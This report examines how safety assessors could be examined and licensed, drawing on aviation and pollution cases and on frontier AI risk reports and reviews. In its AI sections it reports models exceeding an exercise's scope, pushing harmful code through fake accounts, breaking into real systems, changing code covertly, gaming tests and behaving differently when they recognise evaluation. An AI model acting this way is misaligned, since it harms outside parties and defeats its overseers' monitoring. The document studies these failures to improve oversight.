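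However, the midwives' teachers knew what to teach. Clean hands prevent infection whoever is giving birth, and a nurse can explain this in an afternoon. An assessor has to decide whether particular evidence supports a particular claim, and there may be no simple rule that would prevent most mistakes.

The midwifery study would also be very hard to repeat with assessors. The researchers could detect a fall of 7–8% because childbirth was common and often fatal. There are few safety assessors, and the systems they assess rarely fail. Even if a licence prevented a tenth of serious accidents, the effect might take decades to detect.

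### Do reviewers find the same flaws?

Researchers can learn more quickly by giving several people the same safety case and comparing what they find. In 2006, John Knight, who had co-chaired the ACM's task force on licensing, did this on a small scale with Greenwell and other colleagues in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. Two of the researchers separately read parts of three published safety cases and marked every piece of faulty reasoning they found, then discussed their notes and agreed on a final list.

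| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Marked by both | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all of Europe's airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

Many of the flaws were the kind an assessor ought to catch. In the case for flying aircraft closer together, for example, the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the crews' training was valid rested on four statements. Only one was about validity. The others were assertions that parts of the training had been specified. The Cambrian assessor accepted evidence with a similar fault.

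The totals for this safety case depend on how repeated errors are counted. The case made the same bad inference 15 times. Reviewer B marked every instance, while Reviewer A marked four and then stopped marking it. If the repeated inference counts only once, Reviewer A found 12 problems and Reviewer B found four. The repeated inference was the only problem they both found.

The two reviewers agreed very little, even though both knew something about faulty reasoning and were looking for it. Reviewer A had more training and experience in logic and found a wider variety of flaws, so knowledge may help, but two people are far too few to show this. The researchers also chose safety cases that someone without expert knowledge of the industry could follow, and judged only the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. Professional assessors who know the technology might agree more.

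Credentials might not improve safety judgements. In the European ASSURANCE project, which Lauridsen and colleagues described in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (2002), seven teams of risk analysts studied the same ammonia storage plant. Their estimates of how often the same accident would happen sometimes differed by orders of magnitude. The teams were specialists with established methods, so a client could have had good reason to hire any of them and could have received a very different estimate depending on which it chose.

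Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for flaws in safety arguments, some with a list of common fallacies and some without. Years later, Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* reviewed proposals to write safety arguments in formal logic so that computers could check them. Graydon found it was still unknown how well human reviewers spot even the purely logical errors that a computer could detect. None of the types of flaw in the three safety cases was strictly of that kind, so people would still have to look for those flaws.

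Like Brundage and colleagues, Graydon suggests measuring how far assessors agree, here on whether evidence is good enough. A professional body could do this with its own members fairly cheaply. In *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), reviewers did a similar exercise with smaller pieces of work, scoring the parts of 171 AI-generated objections to two safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They gave 0 for a missing part, 1 for a generic one and 2 for one that was specific and reasonable, and the researchers analysed how far the scores agreed. An examiner could use the same scale to mark candidates' own objections.

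However, closer agreement between assessors can be a drawback if they agree because they miss the same problems. Kantorowitz tested having several teams inspect the same software requirements. If nine teams each have a 35% chance of finding a defect and their chances are independent, at least one team should find it 98% of the time (1 − 0.65⁹). In practice, the nine teams together found only 78% of the defects. The teams were all students on the same degree course and used the same inspection method, so they tended to miss the same things. A credential that trains every assessor in the same way could have this effect too, in which case two registered assessors might be less useful than one registered assessor and one capable outsider.

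No published study appears to compare how well credentialed and uncredentialed reviewers judge safety cases. Records on England's building inspectors are too poor to make such a comparison. Registered assessors plausibly judge better, but the evidence for this comes from other occupations and from people's views about what caused particular accidents.

Such an experiment would not be very difficult. Researchers could put known flaws into several safety cases and give them to registered and unregistered assessors with similar experience. This would show which group finds more flaws, but not which group would be more likely to refuse to close a finding when the client is in a hurry.

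### The adviser that had not read the reports

Accident inquiries show how assessors fail on real projects, with clients and deadlines. They are a biased sample of assessors' work, because nobody holds an inquiry when an assessor catches a fatal mistake. But they can help distinguish assessors who did not know enough from those who did not look properly, or who looked but gave in to pressure.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and much of *The Nimrod Review* (2009) is about the aircraft's safety case. BAE Systems had done most of the work on the safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave thought the safety case had been the best chance to find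 the design flaws behind the fire, and that it had missed them.

BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. An adviser who read BAE's reports should have noticed, but QinetiQ supported the safety case without reading them. QinetiQ also never clarified its role, and sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the meeting where the customer accepted the work.

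Assessors do not need an exam to know that they should read a report before endorsing it. QinetiQ employed many capable engineers, and more technical training would not have solved the problem of reports being endorsed unread. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. If everyone expects the safety case to confirm what they already believe, reading it carefully can seem like a waste of time.

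A code of conduct might have given QinetiQ's staff a personal reason to read the reports. But if nobody had looked into their work until an aircraft was lost, the threat of punishment would probably have seemed remote.

### New software on an old aircraft

Lack of knowledge played a larger part in the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor made MCAS do this repeatedly.

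The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of aviation regulators from several countries, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had known too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved in its approval, to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not foreseen. The team thought FAA specialists would probably have demanded a closer examination if they had fully understood this.

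Better-qualified certifiers would have helped the FAA to some extent, because someone with long experience of flight controls would have been more likely to ask what MCAS did and how much authority it had over the stabiliser. But even an expert cannot judge a function that the manufacturer has not properly described. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which tests language models as reviewers of safety cases, notes that people who write these arguments may assume that the reviewer knows as much about the system as they do. Reviewers then have to search for the argument and its evidence before they can assess them.

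Boeing's assessors also faced pressure. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who are supposed to represent the regulator while Boeing pays their salaries. Boeing selects them for their technical knowledge, under the FAA's oversight, so they already hold a kind of credential. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In it, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

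The committee also found that several of these representatives knew of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. Boeing had concluded that such a delay could be catastrophic, but the representatives did not tell the FAA. They understood the aircraft well enough to know that the result mattered, and they would have passed an exam on flight controls.

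Most of the failures these inquiries found would therefore have been hard for an examiner to predict. Even the IRSE's workplace assessments did not stop a licensed tester at Waterloo from fitting wires he was not allowed to design. Better knowledge might have helped at the FAA, but it would have made much less difference to an adviser who did not read the reports or an engineer who was afraid to speak up.

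### The same auditors under new rules

If pressure is the problem, changing whom assessors depend on may be more effective than changing what they know. There is an unusually good experiment on this, although it involved pollution rather than safety cases.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator had approved the auditors in advance, so all of them had a credential. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

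- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Reports under the old system were badly misleading. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, a common kind of air pollution, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Incompetence doesn't easily explain this, because an auditor who was bad at measuring would also have reported some readings that were much too high.

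Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less, and the worst polluters made the largest reductions. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, even though their knowledge and credentials were the same under both.

This is much stronger evidence than any study of credentials for assessors, because random selection rules out most other explanations. It supports the Building Control Independent Panel's wish to stop developers choosing their own inspectors. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements.

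A chimney auditor's work is also easier to check than a safety assessor's, because a second engineer can measure the same smoke and show that the first reading was false. If a second assessor reads the same safety case and reaches a different conclusion, the client does not know which of them is right. Repeated assessments should still expose an assessor who has not read the documents, as QinetiQ had not, and make it riskier to ignore an obvious gap. They would be less useful for catching an honest mistake that most assessors would make.

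Better incentives also cannot give assessors knowledge they lack. The auditors in Gujarat already knew how to measure pollution, so they could report accurately once it was in their interest. An independent, well-paid assessor who had never heard of a common kind of failure would still miss it.

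## What an assessor of frontier AI safety claims would need to know

Gujarat's auditors had an accepted way to measure smoke, but people who assess whether a frontier AI model is safe have fewer accepted methods. An examiner needs to know which parts of the assessors' work have agreed answers. The best way to find out is to follow a real assessment and see what the assessors needed to know.

### Anthropic's claim

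Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has 186 pages on catastrophic risks from its models, covering misalignment (models pursuing goals nobody intended), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low" for the models it had on 15 July, the most capable of which were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it calls Model 2. The rating was previously "very low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

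Anthropic was mainly concerned about a model that has powerful access inside an organisation and uses it to tamper with systems or decisions. Such a model might falsify safety research, for example, or copy itself to computers that nobody monitors. Anthropic lists eight pathways like these, and considers three types of misalignment that could lead to them:

- misalignment that people have already observed
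- unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in most situations
- unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations

For each type, the reasoning is roughly:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm if nobody stops it × chance that nobody stops it

Much of the argument depends on the further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could undermine Anthropic's tests and monitoring without leaving evidence. A long search found no severe misalignment, which is reassuring if the models lack these capabilities but much weaker evidence if they have them.

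Multiplying the failure probabilities of tests and monitoring is also risky, because the failures may be related. Suppose there is a 10% chance that tests have missed a serious misalignment and a 10% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But a model that can fool the tests may also be able to fool the monitors, so the chance that both fail could be close to 10%.

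### What METR examined

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

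So they agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with much of the support for it. This matters because a conclusion that depends on models having limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. That version contained examples that the public one left out, which made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not check the report against the original records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

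They also reviewed the report before an important piece of evidence was public. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the model using fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve harmful code. Anthropic had not reviewed these transcripts when it wrote its risk report. It published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), three days after METR's review.

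METR has had better access in other reviews. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) saw redacted passages and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which METR had access to internal models and their raw reasoning. Because access varies, an assessor has to know what to ask for and which conclusions to avoid if the developer refuses.

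Anyone who reviews a claim like Anthropic's has to take roughly the following steps.

| Step | Knowledge required |
|---|---|
| Work out which models, dates and harms the claim covers | How developers use their own models, and what a misaligned or misused model could do |
| Judge whether the models could act covertly | How to design capability tests, and what a failed test proves |
| Judge whether tests would have revealed misalignment | How training shapes behaviour, how models react to being tested, and what interpretability can show |
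| Judge whether safeguards would stop harmful actions | Computer security, and how often monitors miss things |
| Decide whether the claims together justify "low" | Safety arguments and probability |
| Decide how confident to be | How to weigh expert opinion, and the limits of one's own access and expertise |

Few people know all of this, but the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group lets a team hold the necessary competences jointly, so safety engineers and machine learning researchers could each contribute their own expertise.

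### Training and capability tests

An assessor has to understand how developers train a model. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Experts agree on these basics, and an examiner could test assessors on them now.

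It is harder to judge what the training did to a particular model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes how the company evaluated its training environments, monitored the training data and tested the monitoring. It also discusses "Goodharting", in which a model learns to score well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to capture. An assessor who did not know about this might take a better test score as proof of a better model.

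*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists some of the training problems covered in the August report. One is that graders put pressure on the reasoning that models write before they answer. If training rewards reasoning that looks harmless, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it does, so monitors would learn less from reading it. A candidate should be able to explain this danger, but determining how far it affected Mythos 5 is a research problem.

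METR's agreement with Anthropic depended on the models' limited capabilities, so an assessor has to know how to measure capability and how far to trust the result. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June 2026. The model sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions, and on a separate research task it chose poor measures of success. But METR could not use the software tasks to put an upper limit on the model's capabilities. It also used past trends and a little information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

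In its September assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) depended even more on Anthropic. METR's main evidence was scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with background information on earlier models. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

Both assessments were about AI research, but tests of covert capabilities have a similar difficulty, because a model that fails may still succeed with better instructions or more attempts, and it might be failing on purpose. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to check that a test measures what it is supposed to and that its results apply to real use. An examiner can ask candidates to find such faults in a test, but not to say exactly what a frontier model can do, because the experts cannot do that either.

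The statistics an assessor would need are much more settled. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% interval for the true rate would be about 11% to 35%. If none of the 43 runs had gone wrong, the true rate could still plausibly have been as high as 7%. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and even then the assessor would know little about situations unlike the test.

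Assessors must also know what popular measures mean. METR's "time horizon" estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. One of the measure's main authors warned in a January note (METR, 2026) that it does not measure how long an AI can work independently, and that many people overstate its precision. An exam could easily test whether assessors understand this.

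### When a model knows it is a test

Testers learn less from a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the March review of Opus 4.6, the main disagreement between METR (2026) and Anthropic was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that this awareness might be more common than it believed.

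Researchers can use interpretability tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being evaluated. These tools are meant to turn the model's internal activity into something people can understand, which helps when the model's output does not mention its suspicions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with these tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence linked the model's awareness to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

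The 43% figure doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves when nobody is testing it, because awareness of being tested might have changed a choice for better or worse, and by a little or a lot. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, an assessor cannot know how much to discount a good result.

The interpretability evidence is also uncertain. The tools reveal only part of what happens inside a model, so finding no sign of suspicion does not prove there was none. If another AI model classifies the readings, an assessor has to ask how often it is wrong. The assessor should know what counts as a good check on the tools, but does not need to be able to build them.

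In the AISI incident, according to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is that training had improved, which would be good news for safety. The other is that the newer models realised they were being tested, in which case the better results would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. Both organisations have experts who have worked with the evidence, so more studying for an exam cannot settle a disagreement like this.

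### Threats and safeguards

A threat model describes how harm could happen. For misuse, it starts with a person who wants to do harm, and an assessor asks how much more that person could do with the AI than without it. At least in areas like cybercrime, specialists already know a lot about who might attempt such harm and what they would need.

Misalignment can cause harm without anyone intending it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put frontier models in simulated high-stakes jobs and found four kinds of failure, including covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts in a way that would affect what happened later. The researchers designed the situations, so the experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in a real company.

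An experiment also cannot show that a list of threats is complete. Anthropic argues that its eight pathways are enough, but an assessor can only test that by trying to think of a ninth. Safety engineers have the same difficulty with any new system, though those in an established industry can learn from past accidents.

Safeguards are easier to examine because an assessor can check many of them directly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous content, that the company didn't notice for eleven months. Someone who asked only how accurate the filter was would have missed the gap. A good assessor would also ask which traffic the filter covered and how the company knew it was working.

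Anthropic's search for other security incidents is an even better case study. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. METR's involvement therefore helped expose the gap before METR had read the transcripts.

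Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That is reassuring, but four incidents is a small test of the search. If the search caught only 80% of such incidents, it would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Claude was also reviewing other Claude models, so an assessor should ask whether it might share their blind spots. People trained in statistics and security should think of both points without new research.

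### Arguments and expert judgement

An assessor can break a safety case for a signalling system or a risk report for an AI model into claims and check whether the evidence supports each one. In May 2026, METR did this for Anthropic's earlier report on automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). People were finding similar gaps in safety cases long before frontier AI.

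Judging the claims as a whole is harder. An assessor may accept that each claim is more likely true than not and still not know whether they would fail together. For example, the same covert capability could defeat both the tests and the monitors. No accident record exists to settle the question, so assessors have to rely on expert judgement.

Researchers in other fields have methods for testing expert judgement. Roger Cooke developed the best-known one for subjects such as nuclear safety. Experts first answer questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. They give ranges as well as best guesses, and the organiser gives more weight to experts whose ranges were narrow and usually contained the right answer. For AI, the questions could be about how a forthcoming model will score on a test, or how many harmful actions a monitor will catch.

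Assessors can learn the method, but there is little reason yet to think that someone who forecasts test scores well can also judge the chance of a catastrophe. Even people with unusually good evidence remain uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data, but researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other experts cannot check METR's judgement properly.

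In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk from automated research, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. Two competent assessors could therefore agree about the current risk but disagree about whether it is time to act.

### A draft syllabus

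The syllabus below follows the three headings the Independent Safety Assurance Working Group uses for safety assessors. "Settled" means most competent people would agree on what a good answer looks like, "contested" means experts with the same evidence could reasonably disagree, and "missing" means nobody appears to have a tested method for frontier AI yet. The last column gives a recent example of the problem or the method.

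| Topic | What a candidate should be able to do | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical skills** | | | |
| Test statistics | Calculate what a number of clean runs proves | Settled | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Capability limits | Say whether a model's failures show that it lacks an ability | Contested | METR, June 2026 |
| Test awareness | Estimate how much it changed a model's behaviour | Missing | cheema, November 2026 |
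| Interpretability | Explain what a reading supports and what else could explain it | Contested | cheema, November 2026 |
| Safeguards and security | Find the systems or records that a check left out | Settled | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Missed detections | Estimate how many harmful actions monitoring would miss | Contested | Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Structure of a safety argument | Find a conclusion that the evidence does not support | Settled | METR, May 2026 |
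| Overall risk | Combine claims that could all fail for the same reason | Contested | Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 |
| Expert judgement | Collect forecasts of catastrophic risk and decide how much to trust them | Missing | METR, November 2026 |
| **Behaviour** | | | |
| Independence | Recognise undue influence and disclose what the developer could change | Settled | METR, September 2026 |
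| Forming a judgement | Decide correctly whether a developer's whole case is good enough | Missing | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
| **Knowledge** | | | |
| Training | Explain the stages and what can go wrong in each | Settled | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Effects of training | Say why a new model behaves better than an old one | Contested | XenoSpectrum, October 2026 |
| Misuse | Describe the main ways people could use a model to do harm | Settled | Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 |
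| Misalignment | Judge whether a list of threats is complete | Contested | Anthropic, August 2026 |

Of the two topics under behaviour, independence is much easier to examine than overall judgement. The Working Group expects assessors to recognise when someone is compromising their independence, and it is usually possible to say how they should respond. For example, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of Mythos 5.1, and METR disclosed this and signed off the final text. An examiner could ask which edits an assessor should refuse. But nobody can yet mark a candidate's overall judgement of a frontier model as right or wrong.

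### What others have written down

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins et al., 2021), from the University of York, is the most detailed guidance on arguing that machine learning is safe. It takes developers through six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and argues that the evidence is good enough. If a vehicle's software has to detect pedestrians, for instance, the developer must justify the choice of training images and show that they cover the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

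This would be useful in any syllabus because it gives an assessor specific things to look for. But it starts from a component with a defined task and setting. A frontier model may be used both to write software and to give medical advice, so nobody can list everything its training data should cover.

Habli and colleagues, also at York, tried to close this gap in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). They extend the approach to general-purpose models, with particular attention to dangerous behaviour that emerges from advanced capabilities. Their work gives assessors a better structure for the argument but cannot supply the missing measurements, such as how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour.

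Standards for machinery and vehicles are limited in similar ways. The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 explains how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, but only when the designers intend it to act within specified limits. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including its data, testing and safety argument. Both assume that engineers can define the machine's purpose. An assessor can learn useful practices from them, such as checking whether the tests match the operating conditions, but neither covers a model that might conceal what it can do.

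Another technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), is unusually explicit about what engineers do not know. It sorts AI technology into three groups, depending on whether existing functional safety standards are enough, engineers can identify extra methods to fill the gaps, or no suitable methods are available. Anthropic's argument about unknown misalignment would be hard to place in any group but the last. An AI syllabus could do the same by giving candidates marks for recognising questions that current methods cannot answer.

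ISACA's certificate for AI auditors covers three areas: AI governance and risk, AI operations, and auditing tools and techniques. Someone who masters these should be able to check whether a developer followed its own procedures, which would be useful on an assessment team. But the certificate is also for auditors of ordinary business systems, and the three areas would do little to help an assessor judge whether an alignment test would detect a deceptive model.

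An examiner could take much of the settled material from existing sources. York's guidance covers safety arguments, auditors' syllabuses cover records and controls, and statistics courses cover confidence intervals. Material on test awareness and misalignment would have to come from papers and company reports that are often only months old.

### Is enough settled to examine?

The case for examining assessors on a core of knowledge is stronger than the number of contested topics suggests, because several of the known mistakes in Anthropic's evidence were ordinary ones. A search left out some transcripts, nobody noticed a gap in a filter for eleven months, and an earlier report drew a conclusion its evidence did not adequately support. Assessors have to know where to look to find problems like these, but they do not have to solve alignment.

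That list is biased towards settled topics, though, because mistakes there are easier to find. People can recognise a missed transcript as a mistake because they know what the right answer would have been. Nobody can yet be sure whether Anthropic or AISI is wrong about why the newer models behaved better, so an error there would not appear on any such list. The settled topics may therefore seem more important than they are.

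The opposing argument is that a person could get full marks on the core and still be no better than anyone else at the decision that matters. METR's reviewers had to judge whether the models were capable enough to cause a catastrophe covertly, and no calculation could have settled that. ACM's objection to the software engineering exam also applies, because an exam limited to generally accepted knowledge would leave out much of what makes these systems dangerous.

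These positions differ on whether knowing the core helps people with questions that cannot be answered from it. It probably does to some extent. Someone who understands why 43 runs without a failure are still consistent with a 7% failure rate is less likely to mistake a good test result for proof of safety. They may not know the true risk, but they can say how much the evidence supports and what would change the conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues did this when they agreed that the risk was low but said the report was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

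An examiner can test contested topics in the same way. For example, a candidate could be given two explanations for the newer models' better behaviour, training and test awareness, and asked what each predicts and what experiment could tell them apart. It would be unfair to give marks for choosing only one of the explanations. The candidate's answer would show whether they understand the disagreement, though not whether they would judge a real model correctly.

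So the core has enough settled knowledge for an exam, as long as nobody treats a pass as proof that someone can decide whether a frontier model is safe. But the core will probably matter less to that decision over time. In July 2026, the best reason to believe Anthropic's claim was that its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Once models are that capable, an assessor will have to rely on alignment tests and safeguards instead, and will need better answers to the questions that experts still dispute.

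## What a licensing scheme for AI assessors would need

An exam on settled knowledge cannot show how well an assessor judges a developer's whole safety case, and experience may not show it either. If an assessor accepts a weak case and no catastrophe follows, the decision looks like a good one. The developer may replace the model within a year, before any fault has had time to appear.

Smaller failures come to light sooner, though. Anthropic eventually found the eleven-month gap in its filter and the break-in its first search had missed. An assessor who had approved the filter or the search would then have learned they were wrong. A licensing scheme could judge assessors on results like these and on practice cases whose flaws the examiners already know. This could identify people who regularly miss serious gaps or are much surer than the evidence allows, but it would not prove that anyone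 can foresee a catastrophe.

### The person, the lead or the task

A scheme could give all assessors the same general licence, license only the people who lead assessments, or license each kind of work separately. A general licence would be the cheapest to run, which matters in such a small occupation. It would also let assessors change subjects as the technology changes. But a client could not tell from it whether the holder knows a particular subject, such as biological weapons.

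Licensing only the leads would focus effort on the most important decision. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors might have to sign their findings, because signatures have improved results in financial auditing. They also point out that a lead could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. A licensing body could make this harder by asking leads to record which evidence they examined themselves.

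Separate licences for each task would give clients the most information about an assessor but would be the most expensive to run. A reasonable compromise is to license assessors in a few broad categories, with a further licence for lead assessors.

| Licence | What the holder could sign | A flaw that examiners could plant |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk | How much the model would help an attacker | Testers gave the model poor instructions, so it looked less capable than it is |
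| Biological risk | How much the model would help someone make a weapon | The people working without the model had expert help |
| Misalignment | Whether tests and monitoring would reveal dangerous behaviour | The model behaved well in a test that it recognised |
| Security | Whether someone could steal or alter the model | A backup copy sits outside the protected network |
| Lead assessor | Whether the claims together support the conclusion | Two safeguards would fail for the same reason |

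Developers already divide the work roughly like this. Anthropic works with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Some dangers belong to two categories. A misaligned model that copies its own weights to an outside computer is also a security problem, and each specialist might assume that the other had covered it. The lead would be responsible for noticing such gaps, so a lead should hold at least one category licence and then pass a separate assessment, as a signalling design verifier does.

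### A logbook with predictions in it

Candidates could begin by working on real assessments under a licensed lead and keeping a logbook, as signalling engineers do. Much of the work is reading, so watching candidates all day would waste a supervisor's time. The supervisor would learn more by attending the meeting where the candidate decides what to ask the developer for, or the one where the developer wants a finding closed. Candidates should also write down their own conclusions before seeing the lead's, because otherwise the logbook may show only that they can agree with the lead.

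The logbook should also contain predictions that can be checked within a year or so. For example, a candidate might give a 30% chance that a developer will find another gap in a filter, or predict how many harmful actions a monitor will catch in its next test. After a few dozen predictions, the licensing body could see whether events the candidate called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time. Some predictions should concern facts that outsiders can establish, because a developer that stops looking for gaps will not report any.

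Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle for AI assessors than for those in railway signalling, where candidates can bring photographs and drawings. When its November assessment of AI-accelerated research was redacted, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A candidate could keep a similar table, but a reviewer would still need to see the evidence itself to judge the candidate's reasoning.

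A reviewer examining an assessor could read the evidence in the developer's office under a strict confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for audit team members who need especially sensitive information. A developer has less to gain from admitting this reviewer than from admitting the assessor, so the scheme would probably need developers to agree to this access in advance.

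### Practice cases with planted flaws

Examiners can avoid the secrecy problem by planting flaws in a safety case written for an imaginary model. No scheme for safety assessors appears to use such a test yet, though Greenwell and colleagues planned similar trials.

Examiners have to count false alarms as well as the flaws a candidate finds. Someone who objects to every claim will find every flaw, but a developer would soon stop taking their objections seriously. Suppose a practice case contains 10 flawed claims and 30 sound ones. The examiners give one penalty point for each false alarm and have to decide how many to give for each missed flaw.

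| Candidate | Flaws found | False alarms | Penalty at 1 point per missed flaw | Penalty at 10 points per missed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 10 | 12 of 30 | 13 | 22 |
| Ben | 7 of 10 | 2 of 30 | 5 | 32 |
| Cal, who objects to everything | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 | 30 | 30 |

Ben wins if a missed flaw and a false alarm carry the same penalty, but Ana wins if the penalty for a missed flaw is ten times as large. They tie when that penalty is five points. Above 18 points, Cal, who reads nothing, beats them both. The examiners therefore cannot simply set an enormous penalty for missed flaws on the grounds that safety comes first. Assessors should not decide alone how much delay and argument to accept to catch one more flaw, because that is partly a question for the public.

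Ten flaws are also too few to separate these candidates reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such flaws a candidate would find runs from about 60% to 98% for Ana and from about 40% to 89% for Ben. The examiners would need several cases and perhaps 50 flaws or more.

Examiners would also have to be careful about what they count as a false alarm. The two reviewers in Greenwell and colleagues' study often marked different problems, so a candidate may well find a real flaw that the examiners left in by accident. A panel should read the supposed false alarms without knowing who raised them and give credit where the candidate is right. Trying each case on experienced assessors first would catch some of these unintended flaws.

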